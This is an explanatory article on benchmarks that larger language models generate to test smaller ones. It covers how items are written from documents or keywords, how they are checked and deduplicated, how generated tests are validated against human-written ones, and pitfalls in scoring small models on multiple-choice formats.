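# Knowledge Benchmarks Written by Stronger Language Models for Testing Smaller Ones, and How Far to Trust Them

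## What a generated knowledge test is and the measures used to judge it

Language models are programs that learn many facts while being trained to predict a very large body of text. A generated knowledge test is an exam on some field that one language model writes and other models answer. The model that writes the test is the generator, and the models being tested, which are usually smaller, are the candidate models. An item consists of a question and its answer key, the answer that counts as correct.

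People build these tests mostly because they need one that nobody has written by hand. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, start from the practitioner's question of which model knows most about a given domain. The question comes up when someone picks a model for a specialised job or as a starting point for further training. A team that trains its own model also wants to know whether the latest stretch of training taught the model anything about the field.

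Some fields have few existing test questions to draw on. In nuclear engineering, the closest existing test had 100 questions, all from experts, and people had to grade every answer on a five-step scale. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,239 items built at Los Alamos National Laboratory from a single textbook. Experts supplied some of the 750 yes-or-no items, and the 206 numerical items came from the textbook's exercises. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a model from Meta, wrote the remaining yes-or-no items and the 283 short-answer ones, and people then removed the ambiguous ones by hand. Teaching, dietetics and caregiving often have no exam to start from, so *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) generated items from professional guidelines instead.

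Low price is another reason to generate tests. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, counted more than 30,000 new models a quarter on the sharing platform Hugging Face, far more than anyone could examine by hand in every field. Their generator, BenchMaker, cost half a cent per item and took about 0.4 minutes to produce each one.

### Why a model can set questions that others cannot answer

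The generator usually writes questions from a source document, such as a textbook chapter, so it only has to read. The candidate model has to recall the answer without the document, which is much harder. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, call this "task asymmetry". In their example, a passage on the Seven Years' War mentions that French naval deployments in 1757 defended the fortress of Louisbourg. A Llama model used the passage to write a question about the year of that defence, with 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758 as the options. It could do so by finding the date in the passage, without knowing any Canadian history, whereas the candidate model has to know the date to answer.

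A model answers closed-book when it does not have the source document and open-book when it does. Accuracy is much higher open-book, even for text that the model has already trained on. *NanoKnow* (2026) gives small models of several sizes from one family, nanochat, passages from their own training data. Accuracy jumped for every model, and on average the relative gain was greatest for the smallest. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) still finds a substantial gap between closed-book and open-book answers after training aimed directly at memorising facts.

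The generator doesn't need to be a very large model, either. For *YourBench* (2025), an open-source system that turns documents into tests, twenty annotators checked 2,000 generated questions for clarity and for whether the source text answered them. On average, about 85% passed, and questions from Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), passed at about the same rate. If writing questions required deep knowledge of the field, a model of that size should have done worse.

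Size matters much more for the candidate model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models how well language models recall scholarly references as an S-shaped curve, whose input combines the logarithm of the parameter count with the amount of training data on the topic. Fitted to 16 models, the curve explains about 60% of the variation. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate plausible references. Small candidates move towards this level when the field is narrow, and a test on which they all score at this level can't distinguish between them.

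A closed-book score also measures something a little narrower than "knowledge" suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot recall when asked. Frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts never stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. So when a very small model answers wrongly, it probably never stored the fact, but a large model may have stored it and failed to recall it.

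### Tests from the generator's own memory, and what came after

The earliest system of this kind used no source document. In 2023 Bai, Ying and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of 1,000 domains and then grade the answers. They wanted new questions because published tests can leak into training data. They had also found that GPT-4 misjudged 18 of 100 answers to questions from an existing test, and they reasoned that an examiner should grade more reliably when it had written the questions. On a sample of 100 questions, human experts found all of GPT-4's own answers correct.

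The problem was at the top of the scale, where ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the questions. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) give three reasons to expect this. Without outside help, a generator cannot write questions harder than its own abilities allow, tends to choose well-known topics, and will invent some of its answer keys. They gave the generator Wikipedia articles that the models being tested never saw, and ChatGPT's accuracy on the resulting tests was around 60%.

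The documents account for only part of that drop. Li and colleagues also had the generator search over several rounds for topics on which a candidate did badly. In history, the best model's error rate was 10% on human-written tests and 44% on the generated ones, but only 26% on tests generated without the repeated search.

The ceiling may not matter much for small candidates. On the 2023 test, LLaMA-65B, the best of the older models without conversational training, got full marks on 63% of questions, which leaves plenty of room below the ceiling. Yuan and colleagues returned to generation without documents, starting from only a written description of the field and adding steps to correct the items and make them harder. The hardest fifth of their items produced an average error rate of 76%, about the same as for MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam. In a narrow field, though, the generator's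 knowledge is likely to be patchy. It cannot write questions about facts it lacks, and there is no source text for checking the facts it gets wrong.

Most later work still started from documents. *YourBench* built a general pipeline that turns a collection of documents into a finished test, and so did Majurski and Matuszek. Sharma and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a generator to extract their items from research papers. But in most of their experiments, they judged the result against a test written by the model Claude Sonnet 4. That generated test was their reference benchmark, the test researchers treat as correct when they check another test or metric against it.

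### Perplexity and the question formats

A base model has learned only to continue text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a base model after further training on instructions and conversations. This training can affect a test score more than knowledge does. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with conversational training added, and on the test by Bai and colleagues it got full marks on 96.5% of questions, against 54.3% for LLaMA-13B with five worked examples to imitate. The extra training is unlikely to have nearly doubled what the model knew, so much of the difference must come from knowing how to answer a question.

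The oldest measure of a base model needs no questions at all. Perplexity expresses how poorly a model predicts a text on average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

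Sharma and colleagues object that this average covers every token, including those unrelated to the field. Suppose a single technical term carries the knowledge in a sentence of 20 tokens. If training raises the probability of that term from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, perplexity on the sentence falls by 27%. It falls by the same amount if the model learns nothing about the term but gives each of the other 19 tokens a probability 1.39 times as high, so perplexity alone does not show whether the model learned the term.

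A multiple-choice item offers several answers, and the model being tested picks one. An open-ended item gives only the question, and a person or another model then compares the reply with the answer key. A completion item is an unfinished sentence, and its answer key is the next word or phrase. For example, one sentence on reinforcement learning breaks off after "the use of an Experience", and the key is "Replay". The usual score for a completion item is the prediction rank, the position of the correct token in the model's ordering of all possible tokens, where 1 is best.

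### Three correlations

Researchers check whether a generated test agrees with a human-written one by giving both to the same models and correlating the scores. The figures below are the astronomy scores of five of the eight models in *YourBench*, which includes an attempt to recreate parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.

| Model | Human-written test (%) | Generated test (%) | Place, human-written | Place, generated |
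|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.6 | 70.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.7 | 66.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.7 | 71.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen1 7B | 57.9 | 60.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.1 | 45.1 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation, r, uses the scores themselves and measures how close the five points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x and y are a model's two scores and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.92.

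Spearman's correlation, ρ, throws the scores away and keeps the places. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's correlation, τ, is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs. The tests rank two of these pairs in opposite orders, Llama 3 8B against Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 70B, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

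The 0.92 makes this generated test look better than the 0.60 does, though both are calculated from the same ten scores. All three measures also depend heavily on Llama 2 7B, which scores far below the other models on both tests. Without it, they drop to 0.77, 0.40 and 0.33. The change in first place also rests on little evidence, because the percentages fit a generated test of 71 questions on which Llama 3 8B got one more right than Qwen2.5 7B.

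### Three claims a test can support

The most ambitious use of a score is to claim an absolute level of knowledge, such as that a model knows 70% of a field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term construct validity for how well a score supports the claim drawn from it. Expert reviewers coded 445 articles on language model benchmarks for that paper and found weaknesses in construct validity in almost all of them. Nobody has a list of all the facts in a field from which to draw a fair sample, so the percentage on a generated test depends on what the generator happened to ask and how hard its instructions told it to make the questions. In the recreated MMLU subjects, all eight models scored far lower on the generated social science questions than on the originals (Llama 3 70B went from 92% to 51%), while seven of the eight scored higher on the generated virology questions. A high Pearson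 correlation between original and generated scores would not reveal such a shift, because the correlation stays at 1 even if every model loses exactly 20 points.

A test that is too hard can still produce a correct model ranking, the order of the candidates from best to worst, if it lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. The ranking becomes unreliable when an error favours some candidates over others, such as a format that suits chat models, or when noise hides the small differences between close models. Majurski and Matuszek treat the order as more important than the absolute scores because people mostly run tests to compare models. The standard check on a ranking is concurrent validity, which comes from the theory of psychological testing. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, where scores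 on two independently built tests of the same ability should correlate strongly. How often generated tests pass that check varies with the generator.

The remaining claim is about how one model changes over training. Because the items and the model's general design stay the same, many distortions that would spoil a comparison between different models cancel out. Sharma and colleagues followed OLMo-2, an open model with published intermediate versions, through its training. Its scores on 16 multiple-choice tasks had levelled off by halfway through, although its perplexity kept improving. Its prediction ranks on completion items about physics and society levelled off much more gradually, and improved again when training switched to higher-quality text near the end.

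A correlation across a dozen different models is weak evidence that a test can detect changes of that size, because those models usually differ by much more. The cancelling also fails when training changes how a model responds to questions. Sharma and colleagues found that chat models generally did worse on completion items than the base models they came from, whereas Vicuna did far better than LLaMA on open-ended questions. Someone who tests a model before and after conversational training could therefore conclude that it had lost or gained knowledge, depending on the question format.

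## How the questions are written

To make a test from documents, developers choose the documents, convert them to plain text and split the text into pieces. A language model then selects what to ask about and writes the questions, and a program or another model checks them and removes duplicates. The designs described here differ at almost every step, and one starts from a list of keywords instead of documents.

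An invented paragraph will serve as the example throughout. Suppose it comes from a handbook on conserving archaeological finds:

> Waterlogged timbers shrink and crack if they dry untreated. Conservators therefore soak them in polyethylene glycol (PEG), a waxy substance that replaces the water. Small PEG molecules penetrate the sound core of a timber, while large ones stabilise the decayed outer layer. For the timbers in Chapter 2 we used two baths, first PEG 200 and then PEG 3000.

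The number after "PEG" rises with the size of the molecules.

### Choosing the documents

Majurski and Matuszek used free textbooks for a test of six academic subjects. *YourBench* needed only a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois downloaded 14,115 full research papers and 8,433 abstracts on cancer and radiation biology for *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025).

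Textbooks are a safer source than research papers for a closed-book test. Most of what they contain also appears in many other texts, so a candidate model has had a fair chance to learn it. A research paper contains many doses, sample sizes and results that may appear nowhere else, and a question about one of those mostly tests whether the candidate trained on that paper. However, papers also cover subjects that are not yet in any textbook. The example paragraph contains both kinds of fact. Any good book on the subject would explain what PEG does, but only this handbook records which baths its authors used for the timbers in Chapter 2.

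The date of the source documents also affects what the questions test. *YourBench* comes with 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, to make generators rely on the text in front of them, which they could not have memorised. Such documents are good for testing a generator but poor for testing what a candidate knows, since an older candidate cannot have learned the facts either. Majurski and Matuszek tried their method on two documents that were newer than most of their candidates' training data, a survey paper and the US government's AI Action Plan, and commented that the models had to puzzle out the likely answers. A score on such a test reflects reasoning and general background more than recall.

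### From pages to chunks

The next step is to convert PDFs and web pages into markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. Majurski and Matuszek used two free programs, Docling for PDFs and pandoc for web pages, and kept only the text. *YourBench* uses a vision model (Qwen2.5-72B-VL) to write a short description of each image, then inserts it into the text. This preserves some of the information in the images, but if the vision model misreads a chart, its mistake becomes part of the source, and the generator may write a question about it.

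Gaps in the source cause similar problems. One generated physics question took Germany's renewable share of electricity in 2020 to be 2.4%. Majurski and Matuszek reviewed the question by hand and noted that the table in the source text lacked some of the renewable data, so the answer was correct only relative to that text. A column lost in conversion would have the same effect. Later automatic checks compare the item with the converted text, so they cannot detect what is missing from it. Comparing a few converted pages with the originals is therefore worthwhile, especially pages with tables.

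A program then splits the text into chunks. Current models can read a whole document at once, but Majurski and Matuszek found that chunks help spread the questions across it. *YourBench* adds that models tend to overlook material in long inputs.

The simplest method is to make each section of the document one chunk, which works if the author divided the document sensibly. Majurski and Matuszek did this for most documents but cut the textbooks into blocks of 4,000 tokens. Fixed blocks are easy to produce, but a cut can fall in the middle of an explanation.

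*YourBench* looks for changes of subject instead. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares neighbouring sentences by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. Once a chunk reaches a minimum length, it ends if the similarity to the next sentence falls below a threshold or if adding that sentence would take it over a maximum length.

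Suppose the minimum is 30 tokens, the threshold is 0.5, and the similarities between neighbouring sentences in the example paragraph are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The chunk then ends after the third sentence, and the last sentence, about the two baths, starts a new one. If a generator gets only the new chunk, its input includes the fact that someone used PEG 200 and PEG 3000 but not what PEG is for.

To repair this kind of damage, *YourBench* has a model summarise the whole document, usually in three to five sentences, and gives the generator this summary with every chunk. The summary is only background, so the generator must still support its answer with quotations from the chunk.

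The same system also joins several randomly chosen chunks from different parts of a document and prompts the generator for questions that need more than one of them. These questions can be harder than a single chunk allows. But random chunks may be barely related, and a generator told to connect them may then write a forced question.

Gokdemir and colleagues also split their papers by meaning, with an embedding model trained on biomedical text, and got 173,318 chunks.

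### Deciding what to ask about

If a generator goes straight from a chunk to a question, it may keep writing questions about the most obvious point. To prevent this, Majurski and Matuszek first have it list every topic in the chunk that an expert's exam should cover, each in one sentence. The generator then writes one question for each topic in each chunk. Three documents of roughly 30 chunks each yielded about seven topics per chunk and 194 to 235 questions per document.

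For the example paragraph, the list might contain three topics:

- why conservators replace the water in old timbers
- how the size of PEG molecules determines which part of a timber they treat
- the order of the two baths

Majurski and Matuszek also tried to remove repeated topics by grouping similar ones by their embeddings, but saw no satisfactory improvement. They judged the remaining repeats harmless because these came from different chunks, which lead to different questions.

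*YourBench* has no separate list of topics. Its instructions let the generator write more questions for a chunk with more information and fewer for one with less, and suggest ten types of question, including factual, counterfactual and false-premise questions. The generator therefore doesn't have to produce seven questions from a paragraph that contains two facts, but coverage depends on which questions it produces.

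The paper does define what good coverage would be. Out of all the questions that someone could write about a document, the ideal set Q minimises

α|Q| + β·L_uncov(Q) + γ·L_unif(Q)

where |Q| is the number of questions, L_uncov is a penalty for material that no question touches, and L_unif is a penalty for questions that resemble each other. The weights α, β and γ set the balance, and the source must contain the answer to every question in the set. Finding the best set is not feasible because there are far too many possible sets. In practice the system generates a large number of questions and filters them. The formula is still useful as a reminder that the aims conflict, since any added question that covers something new also makes the test longer.

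Gokdemir and colleagues generated exactly as many candidate questions as they had chunks, one for each.

In all three designs, the amount of text on a subject largely determines its share of the test. If the conservation handbook has 40 pages on wood and four on leather, wood will get about ten times as many questions, whether or not it is ten times as important. Someone who wants a different balance has to impose it, for instance by fixing the number of questions per subject in advance.

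### Writing the item

Majurski and Matuszek give the generator about a page and a half of instructions. The generator must write one question that would challenge even the best experts, with an answer of a single phrase or sentence. The question must not mention the source text or give away its own answer, and an expert must be able to answer it without seeing that text. For multiple-choice tests, the generator also writes three wrong options.

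For each item, the generator writes a justification explaining why the answer is correct. Candidates never see the justification, which is only meant to reduce the number of wrong answer keys. In the open-ended version, the generator writes the justification before the answer so that it can work through the passage first.

The prompt says that the question should be based on the chunk, but also that the best questions need understanding "above and beyond the specific context". To meet the second request, the generator has to add something from memory. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of their textbook items by hand and found that the source did not fully support 16 of them, often because the generator had added correct facts of its own. This may do little harm in a closed-book test as long as the additions are true, but nobody can confirm them from the source.

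*YourBench* specifies moderately difficult questions and requires more information with each one: the type of question, an estimate of its difficulty from 1 to 10, and exact quotations that support the answer. Gokdemir and colleagues had GPT-4.1 summarise and expand on each chunk before writing a question about it. Each question has seven options, so random guessing scores about 14%, compared with 25% for four options.

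A first attempt at the example might be "Which PEG did the conservators use first?" The paragraph answers it clearly, but an expert who has never seen the handbook could not know which conservators it refers to. A better question would be "When conservators treat waterlogged archaeological wood with polyethylene glycol, which part of a timber do the large molecules stabilise?" It concerns a general principle and names the material and the treatment.

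It also matters which model does the writing. *YourBench* compared 26 generators on two measures. Validity is the share of questions that human annotators accepted. The diversity score combines how far apart a generator's questions lie, according to their embeddings, with how evenly they spread over different subjects. It is scaled to the range among the generators, so it shows only how they compare with each other. Four of them illustrate the trade-off:

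| Generator | Validity | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The most reliable generator, o3 mini, was also the most repetitive. Its questions may have kept to simple facts that are easy to find in the text. DeepSeek V3 did well on both reliability and variety, so the trade-off is not strict. Majurski and Matuszek found a similar trade-off with GPT-4.1, whose questions were clear and correct but less varied than those of most other generators.

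This is the main argument for using several generators on the same chunk, as *YourBench* does. Different models write questions about different things, and no single model's habits dominate the test. Majurski and Matuszek also mixed questions from five generators, but they warn that one bad generator can spoil the mixture. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, wrote long questions that nearly every candidate answered correctly. They recommend trying each generator on passages that already have human-written questions before adding it.

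A stronger generator doesn't always stay closer to the source. OpenAI's o4-mini, a capable reasoning model, scored worse on staying close to the source than some smaller models because it often added information from outside it. Phi-4's problem was straying from the topic. Given a passage on Queen Victoria's lonely childhood, it produced a question about how the British Empire's educational policies shaped leadership in the 21st century.

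### Checking items against the source

The quotations in *YourBench* allow a check that needs no further model. A program looks for the passage in the chunk that most resembles each quotation and calculates how well the two match:

match(c) = max over s of 2·LCS(c, s) / ( |c| + |s| )

Here c is the quotation, s is any continuous stretch of the chunk, and |c| and |s| are their lengths in characters. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, even with gaps. An exact quotation scores 1. The program averages the scores of all quotations for an item and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85. This threshold allows small copying errors but removes most quotations that the generator made up.

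The check confirms that the quoted words are in the source, but not that the answer is correct. Suppose a generator writes an item whose answer is that small molecules stabilise the outer layer of a timber, and supports it with the quotation "small ones stabilise the decayed outer layer". The handbook has "large ones" instead. The quotation has 44 characters, and the 39 after its first word match the handbook, so its score is 2 × 39 / (44 + 39) = 0.94. The item passes, although the quotation reverses the meaning of the source.

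An accurate quotation can also be irrelevant. One item in *YourBench* asked how many children a woman had. The answer, four, was correct, but the quotation was a sentence about how positive she was. The sentence was in the article, so it would pass the check, and only the human annotators objected. Because the check averages the scores of an item's quotations, it can also miss an inaccurate one. An item with two perfect quotations and one that scores 0.6 averages 0.87 and is kept.

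Despite these weaknesses, the check is useful. It takes almost no compute, catches invented quotations, and lets a person reviewing the item later go straight to the right place in the source. But a separate check is needed to determine whether the passage supports the answer.

Gokdemir and colleagues used a second prompt to have a model score each question from 1 to 10, based on its clarity, its accuracy, its educational value and the plausibility of its wrong options. With the threshold at 7, the filter rejected just over 90% of the 173,318 questions, leaving 16,680.

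The high rejection rate does not guarantee quality, because it could have other causes. Many parts of a research paper, such as lists of equipment, contain nothing worth asking about, so questions written from them deserve low scores. A model that grades questions may also prefer polished ones on familiar subjects. The remaining questions were not especially hard. Llama 3 8B answered 83% of them correctly closed-book, but only 67% of the questions in an expert-written study guide on the same subject.

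The filter also reduced the test's coverage. Each chunk had only one question, so rejecting 90% of the questions left about 90% of the chunks without one. Having the generator try again on rejected chunks would restore some of that coverage but require more model calls. Each surviving question is stored with its source paper and chunk, so errors can be traced later.

Majurski and Matuszek also had a model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate their questions and answers from 1 to 10, but they used the ratings to identify unreliable generators rather than to discard individual items. They suggest that a second model that checks each new item for faults could prevent most of the errors they found by hand.

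### Removing duplicates

Different generators given the same chunk often write equivalent questions. *YourBench* computes an embedding for every question and groups those with a cosine similarity above 0.9. It keeps one question from each group and gives it a weight equal to the group's size. Ungrouped questions have a weight of 1.

Suppose three generators write nearly the same question about large PEG molecules, and a fourth writes one about why untreated timbers crack. A candidate that answers only the timber question correctly would score 25%. Merging the three similar questions leaves two in total. If both counted equally, the candidate's score would rise to 50%, but with weights of 3 and 1 it stays at 25%. The weights keep the score close to what the full set would have given, while the candidate answers half as many questions.

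*YourBench* gives repeated questions more weight because it treats repetition as a sign that a fact is important. Repetition could equally mean that the fact is easy to turn into a question, in which case the weights favor the most obvious questions. Anyone who wants every fact to count once can merge the questions and ignore the weights.

Similar questions can also have different answers. A question about which part of a timber the large molecules stabilise shares most of its words with one about which part the small molecules penetrate, and their embeddings could well be more than 0.9 similar. Merging them would remove a fact from the test. Comparing the answer keys first would avoid this.

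With features from all three designs, the finished example might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When conservators treat waterlogged archaeological wood with polyethylene glycol, which part of a timber do the large molecules stabilise? |
| Options | A: the sound core; B: the decayed outer layer; C: the joints between timbers; D: the iron nails |
| Answer key | B |
| Justification (hidden from candidates) | Small molecules penetrate the sound core, while large ones stabilise the decayed wood around it. |
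| Quotation | "large ones stabilise the decayed outer layer" (match 1.00) |
| Weight | 3 |
| Source | Conservation handbook, chapter 4, chunk 12 |

### A test from twenty keywords

The reference benchmark in most of Sharma and colleagues' experiments came from a much shorter process. Claude Sonnet 4 received a one-page template and 20 keywords for a field ("reinforcement learning" and "explainable AI", for example) but no documents, so every answer came from what the model had learned in training.

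To help choose the keywords, a program removed common words and general academic vocabulary from abstracts of research papers in the field, then collected recurring phrases of two to seven words. It merged phrases with a cosine similarity above 0.85 and aimed for about 300 keywords per field, of which Claude received the top 20.

The template specifies exactly 1,000 completion items, 50 for each keyword. Each unfinished sentence should have 15 to 40 words and be easy to moderately difficult. It must end in a phrase like "is called a" or "is termed the", including any article the answer needs. The answer key must start with a space, contain no articles or similar small words, and belong to the keyword's subject. The items should also be unambiguous, vary in sentence structure, and cover each subject thoroughly.

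The rules about spaces and articles affect scoring. Most language models encode a word together with the space before it, so " agent" with a space and "agent" without one are different tokens. If the key were "an agent", the first token to predict would be "an", which is easy to guess from grammar alone. Because Sharma and colleagues average the prediction rank over all tokens in the key, easy tokens like this would make candidates look more knowledgeable than they are.

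Claude did not follow all the rules, and two of the three sample items in the template are themselves too short, with fewer than 15 words. Sharma and colleagues print six of Claude's items on artificial intelligence, and five of those are also too short. The sixth copies, word for word, the only sample in the template that is long enough. One of the short items asks for the name of "the technique of updating policies using importance sampling", and its answer key is "importance sampling". A few lines of code could have caught all of these faults by counting words, comparing the items with the template and searching each sentence for its own answer.

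Wrong answer keys are harder to catch, because there is no source text and the template asks for neither a quotation nor a justification.

The required endings also limit what the test can measure. An item on the conservation example might read "The waxy substance that conservators use to replace the water in old waterlogged timbers is called", with the key " polyethylene glycol". A candidate can complete this without knowing anything about large and small molecules. Sentences that end in "is called" are mostly completed with a name, so the test will measure vocabulary better than understanding of how things work.

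The method has three advantages. It works for fields where nobody has collected documents, and base models can answer the items without having to follow instructions. Every keyword also gets the same number of items, however much text exists about it.

### Costs and choice of generator

Generating a test is cheap. *YourBench* made tests for seven subjects for less than $15 in total, and each took under five minutes. Its reported standard errors for the scores imply roughly 5,500 questions, or less than 0.3 cents per question. Yuan and colleagues reported a cost in the same range for BenchMaker, half a cent per question.

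Majurski and Matuszek spent an average of $16 per run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model they used. An average run took about 3.6 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens. Only about half of this went into writing the test, and the rest into running it. The keyword method should be cheaper, since 1,000 short sentences come to a few tens of thousands of tokens and the generator needs no long input.

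Strict filtering multiplies the cost. Gokdemir and colleagues had to generate and grade more than ten questions for each one they kept. Even so, human review is probably the largest expense for anyone who wants to be sure of the items. Annotators for *YourBench* rated 2,000 questions three times each, and the $15 does not include that work.

The generators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Gokdemir and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4. Majurski and Matuszek compared 13 generators, from small open models such as the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to commercial models such as GPT-4.1. For their textbook questions, they used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The strongest of the 26 generators in *YourBench* included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Yuchi and colleagues published their nuclear engineering test in 2026 but used a model from 2024.

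Newer generators will probably misread their sources less often, and Majurski and Matuszek expect that a stronger model might have lowered their error rate. Newer models may still add outside knowledge or repeat themselves, because some of the more capable generators in these studies had these faults. The error rates reported for older generators are therefore a weak guide to the error rate of a test written by a current one, and its builder would need to check a fresh sample of items by hand.

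## Choosing a question format that small models can be scored on

A sound question can still produce a misleading score if the model being tested doesn't answer in the required format. With large models, the problem is often superficial. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that usually gave a bare answer, although the prompt asked for it in a box. A strict scoring program could not parse these replies, but a more lenient one could.

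A small model may be unable to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a model with 0.8 billion parameters by restricting most of its weights to three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, because it answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions. To test whether it had lost its knowledge or only its ability to pick letters, Malik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct letter from the model's internal activations. The classifier got 26.7% right, compared with 43.8% for the original model, so most of this knowledge did seem to be gone. Easier knowledge survived. When the scoring did not depend on letters, the compressed model scored 54.7% on SciQ, a set of simple science questions, compared with 66.0% for the original.

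Two quick checks catch most failures of this kind. The first is the response error rate from *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), the share of replies that do not begin with a valid option. Suppose a model answers 84 of 200 items correctly, but 60 of its replies are unreadable. Its accuracy is 42% overall and 60% on the readable replies. Its true accuracy may lie between the two, since it may have given readable replies mostly to questions it could answer. The second check is to count how often the model picks each letter, because a model that always answers "A" has a response error rate of zero.

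### Letters, option order and worked examples

There are two common ways to score a base model on multiple-choice items. One lists the options in the prompt and takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. The other shows only the question and calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option as a continuation. Long texts have lower probabilities, so scorers usually correct for length:

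score(a) = ln P(a | question) / number of characters in a

Suppose that, on the item about large PEG molecules, a model assigns a log-probability of −7.5 to the wrong option, "the sound core", and −9.6 to the correct one, "the decayed outer layer". The wrong option is more probable. But if each log-probability is divided by the option's length in characters, counting the space in front (15 and 24), the scores are −0.5 and −0.4, and the correct option scores higher.

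*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, compared scoring by answer letter with scoring by option text on 15 models. On a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above it with texts. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with texts. When a 7-billion-parameter model was tested throughout its training, its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while its text score was already informative. The letter score alone would have suggested a sudden gain in knowledge, when the model had largely become better at answering in the letter format.

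Small models still have this problem. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), every 1-billion-parameter model scored at chance on MMLU with letters. But size alone does not decide which method works. The uncompressed 0.8-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues started from scored 44.7% on MMLU with letters and 27.0% with option texts. Gu and colleagues recommend scoring each model both ways and keeping the better result, which seems sensible when nobody knows in advance what a candidate model can do.

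Letters bring further trouble even for models that can use them. Sharma and colleagues ran three experiments on 200 MMLU questions about computer science, half at college level and half at high-school level:

- They gave base models five worked examples and rearranged the options so that the correct answer was A in all five, then B, C and D. Accuracy changed markedly in the smaller models, and to some extent in the larger ones.
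- They gave chat models the test questions with the options shuffled, or with every correct answer under the same letter. Llama-2 7B Chat and OLMo 2 7B Instruct were especially sensitive.
- They tried six wordings of the instructions, from "Pick A, B, C, or D." to a long paragraph of advice. The longer prompts generally lowered accuracy.

Some of these conditions are extreme, since no careful tester would put every correct answer under C. The sample is also only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at an accuracy near 50%, so the smaller shifts could be noise. Still, a difference of a few points between two small models on a single ordering of the answer options is weak evidence that one is better.

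In one case, they asked GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, for the capital of France, with Berlin, Madrid, Paris and Rome as the options. It answered "C", which was correct. When they asked again after three worked examples, on the capitals of Germany, Italy and Spain, it answered "B", for Madrid.

The second prompt added examples and also moved Paris from option C to option D. The examples may have confused GPT-2 XL, or the model may have favoured C on the first question, in which case its answer did not show that it knew the capital. Asking the question with Paris in each of the four positions, with and without the examples, would have separated the effect of the examples from that of the position.

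The same rotation is a good way to fix a whole test. If every item appears in four versions, with the correct answer once under each letter, a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%. This quadruples the number of questions, but small models need little compute. Worked examples should also have a balanced mix of correct letters.

Yes-or-no items are even riskier. The compressed model from Malik and colleagues scored 62.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by giving the same answer every time. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ from its tests because models tended to switch between mostly one answer and mostly the other during training. The nuclear engineering test from Los Alamos consists mostly of yes-or-no items, so its users should check how often each model answers "yes".

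### When the options give the answer away

Multiple choice can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had written extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the copy of MMLU that *YourBench* generated, it scored 61%.

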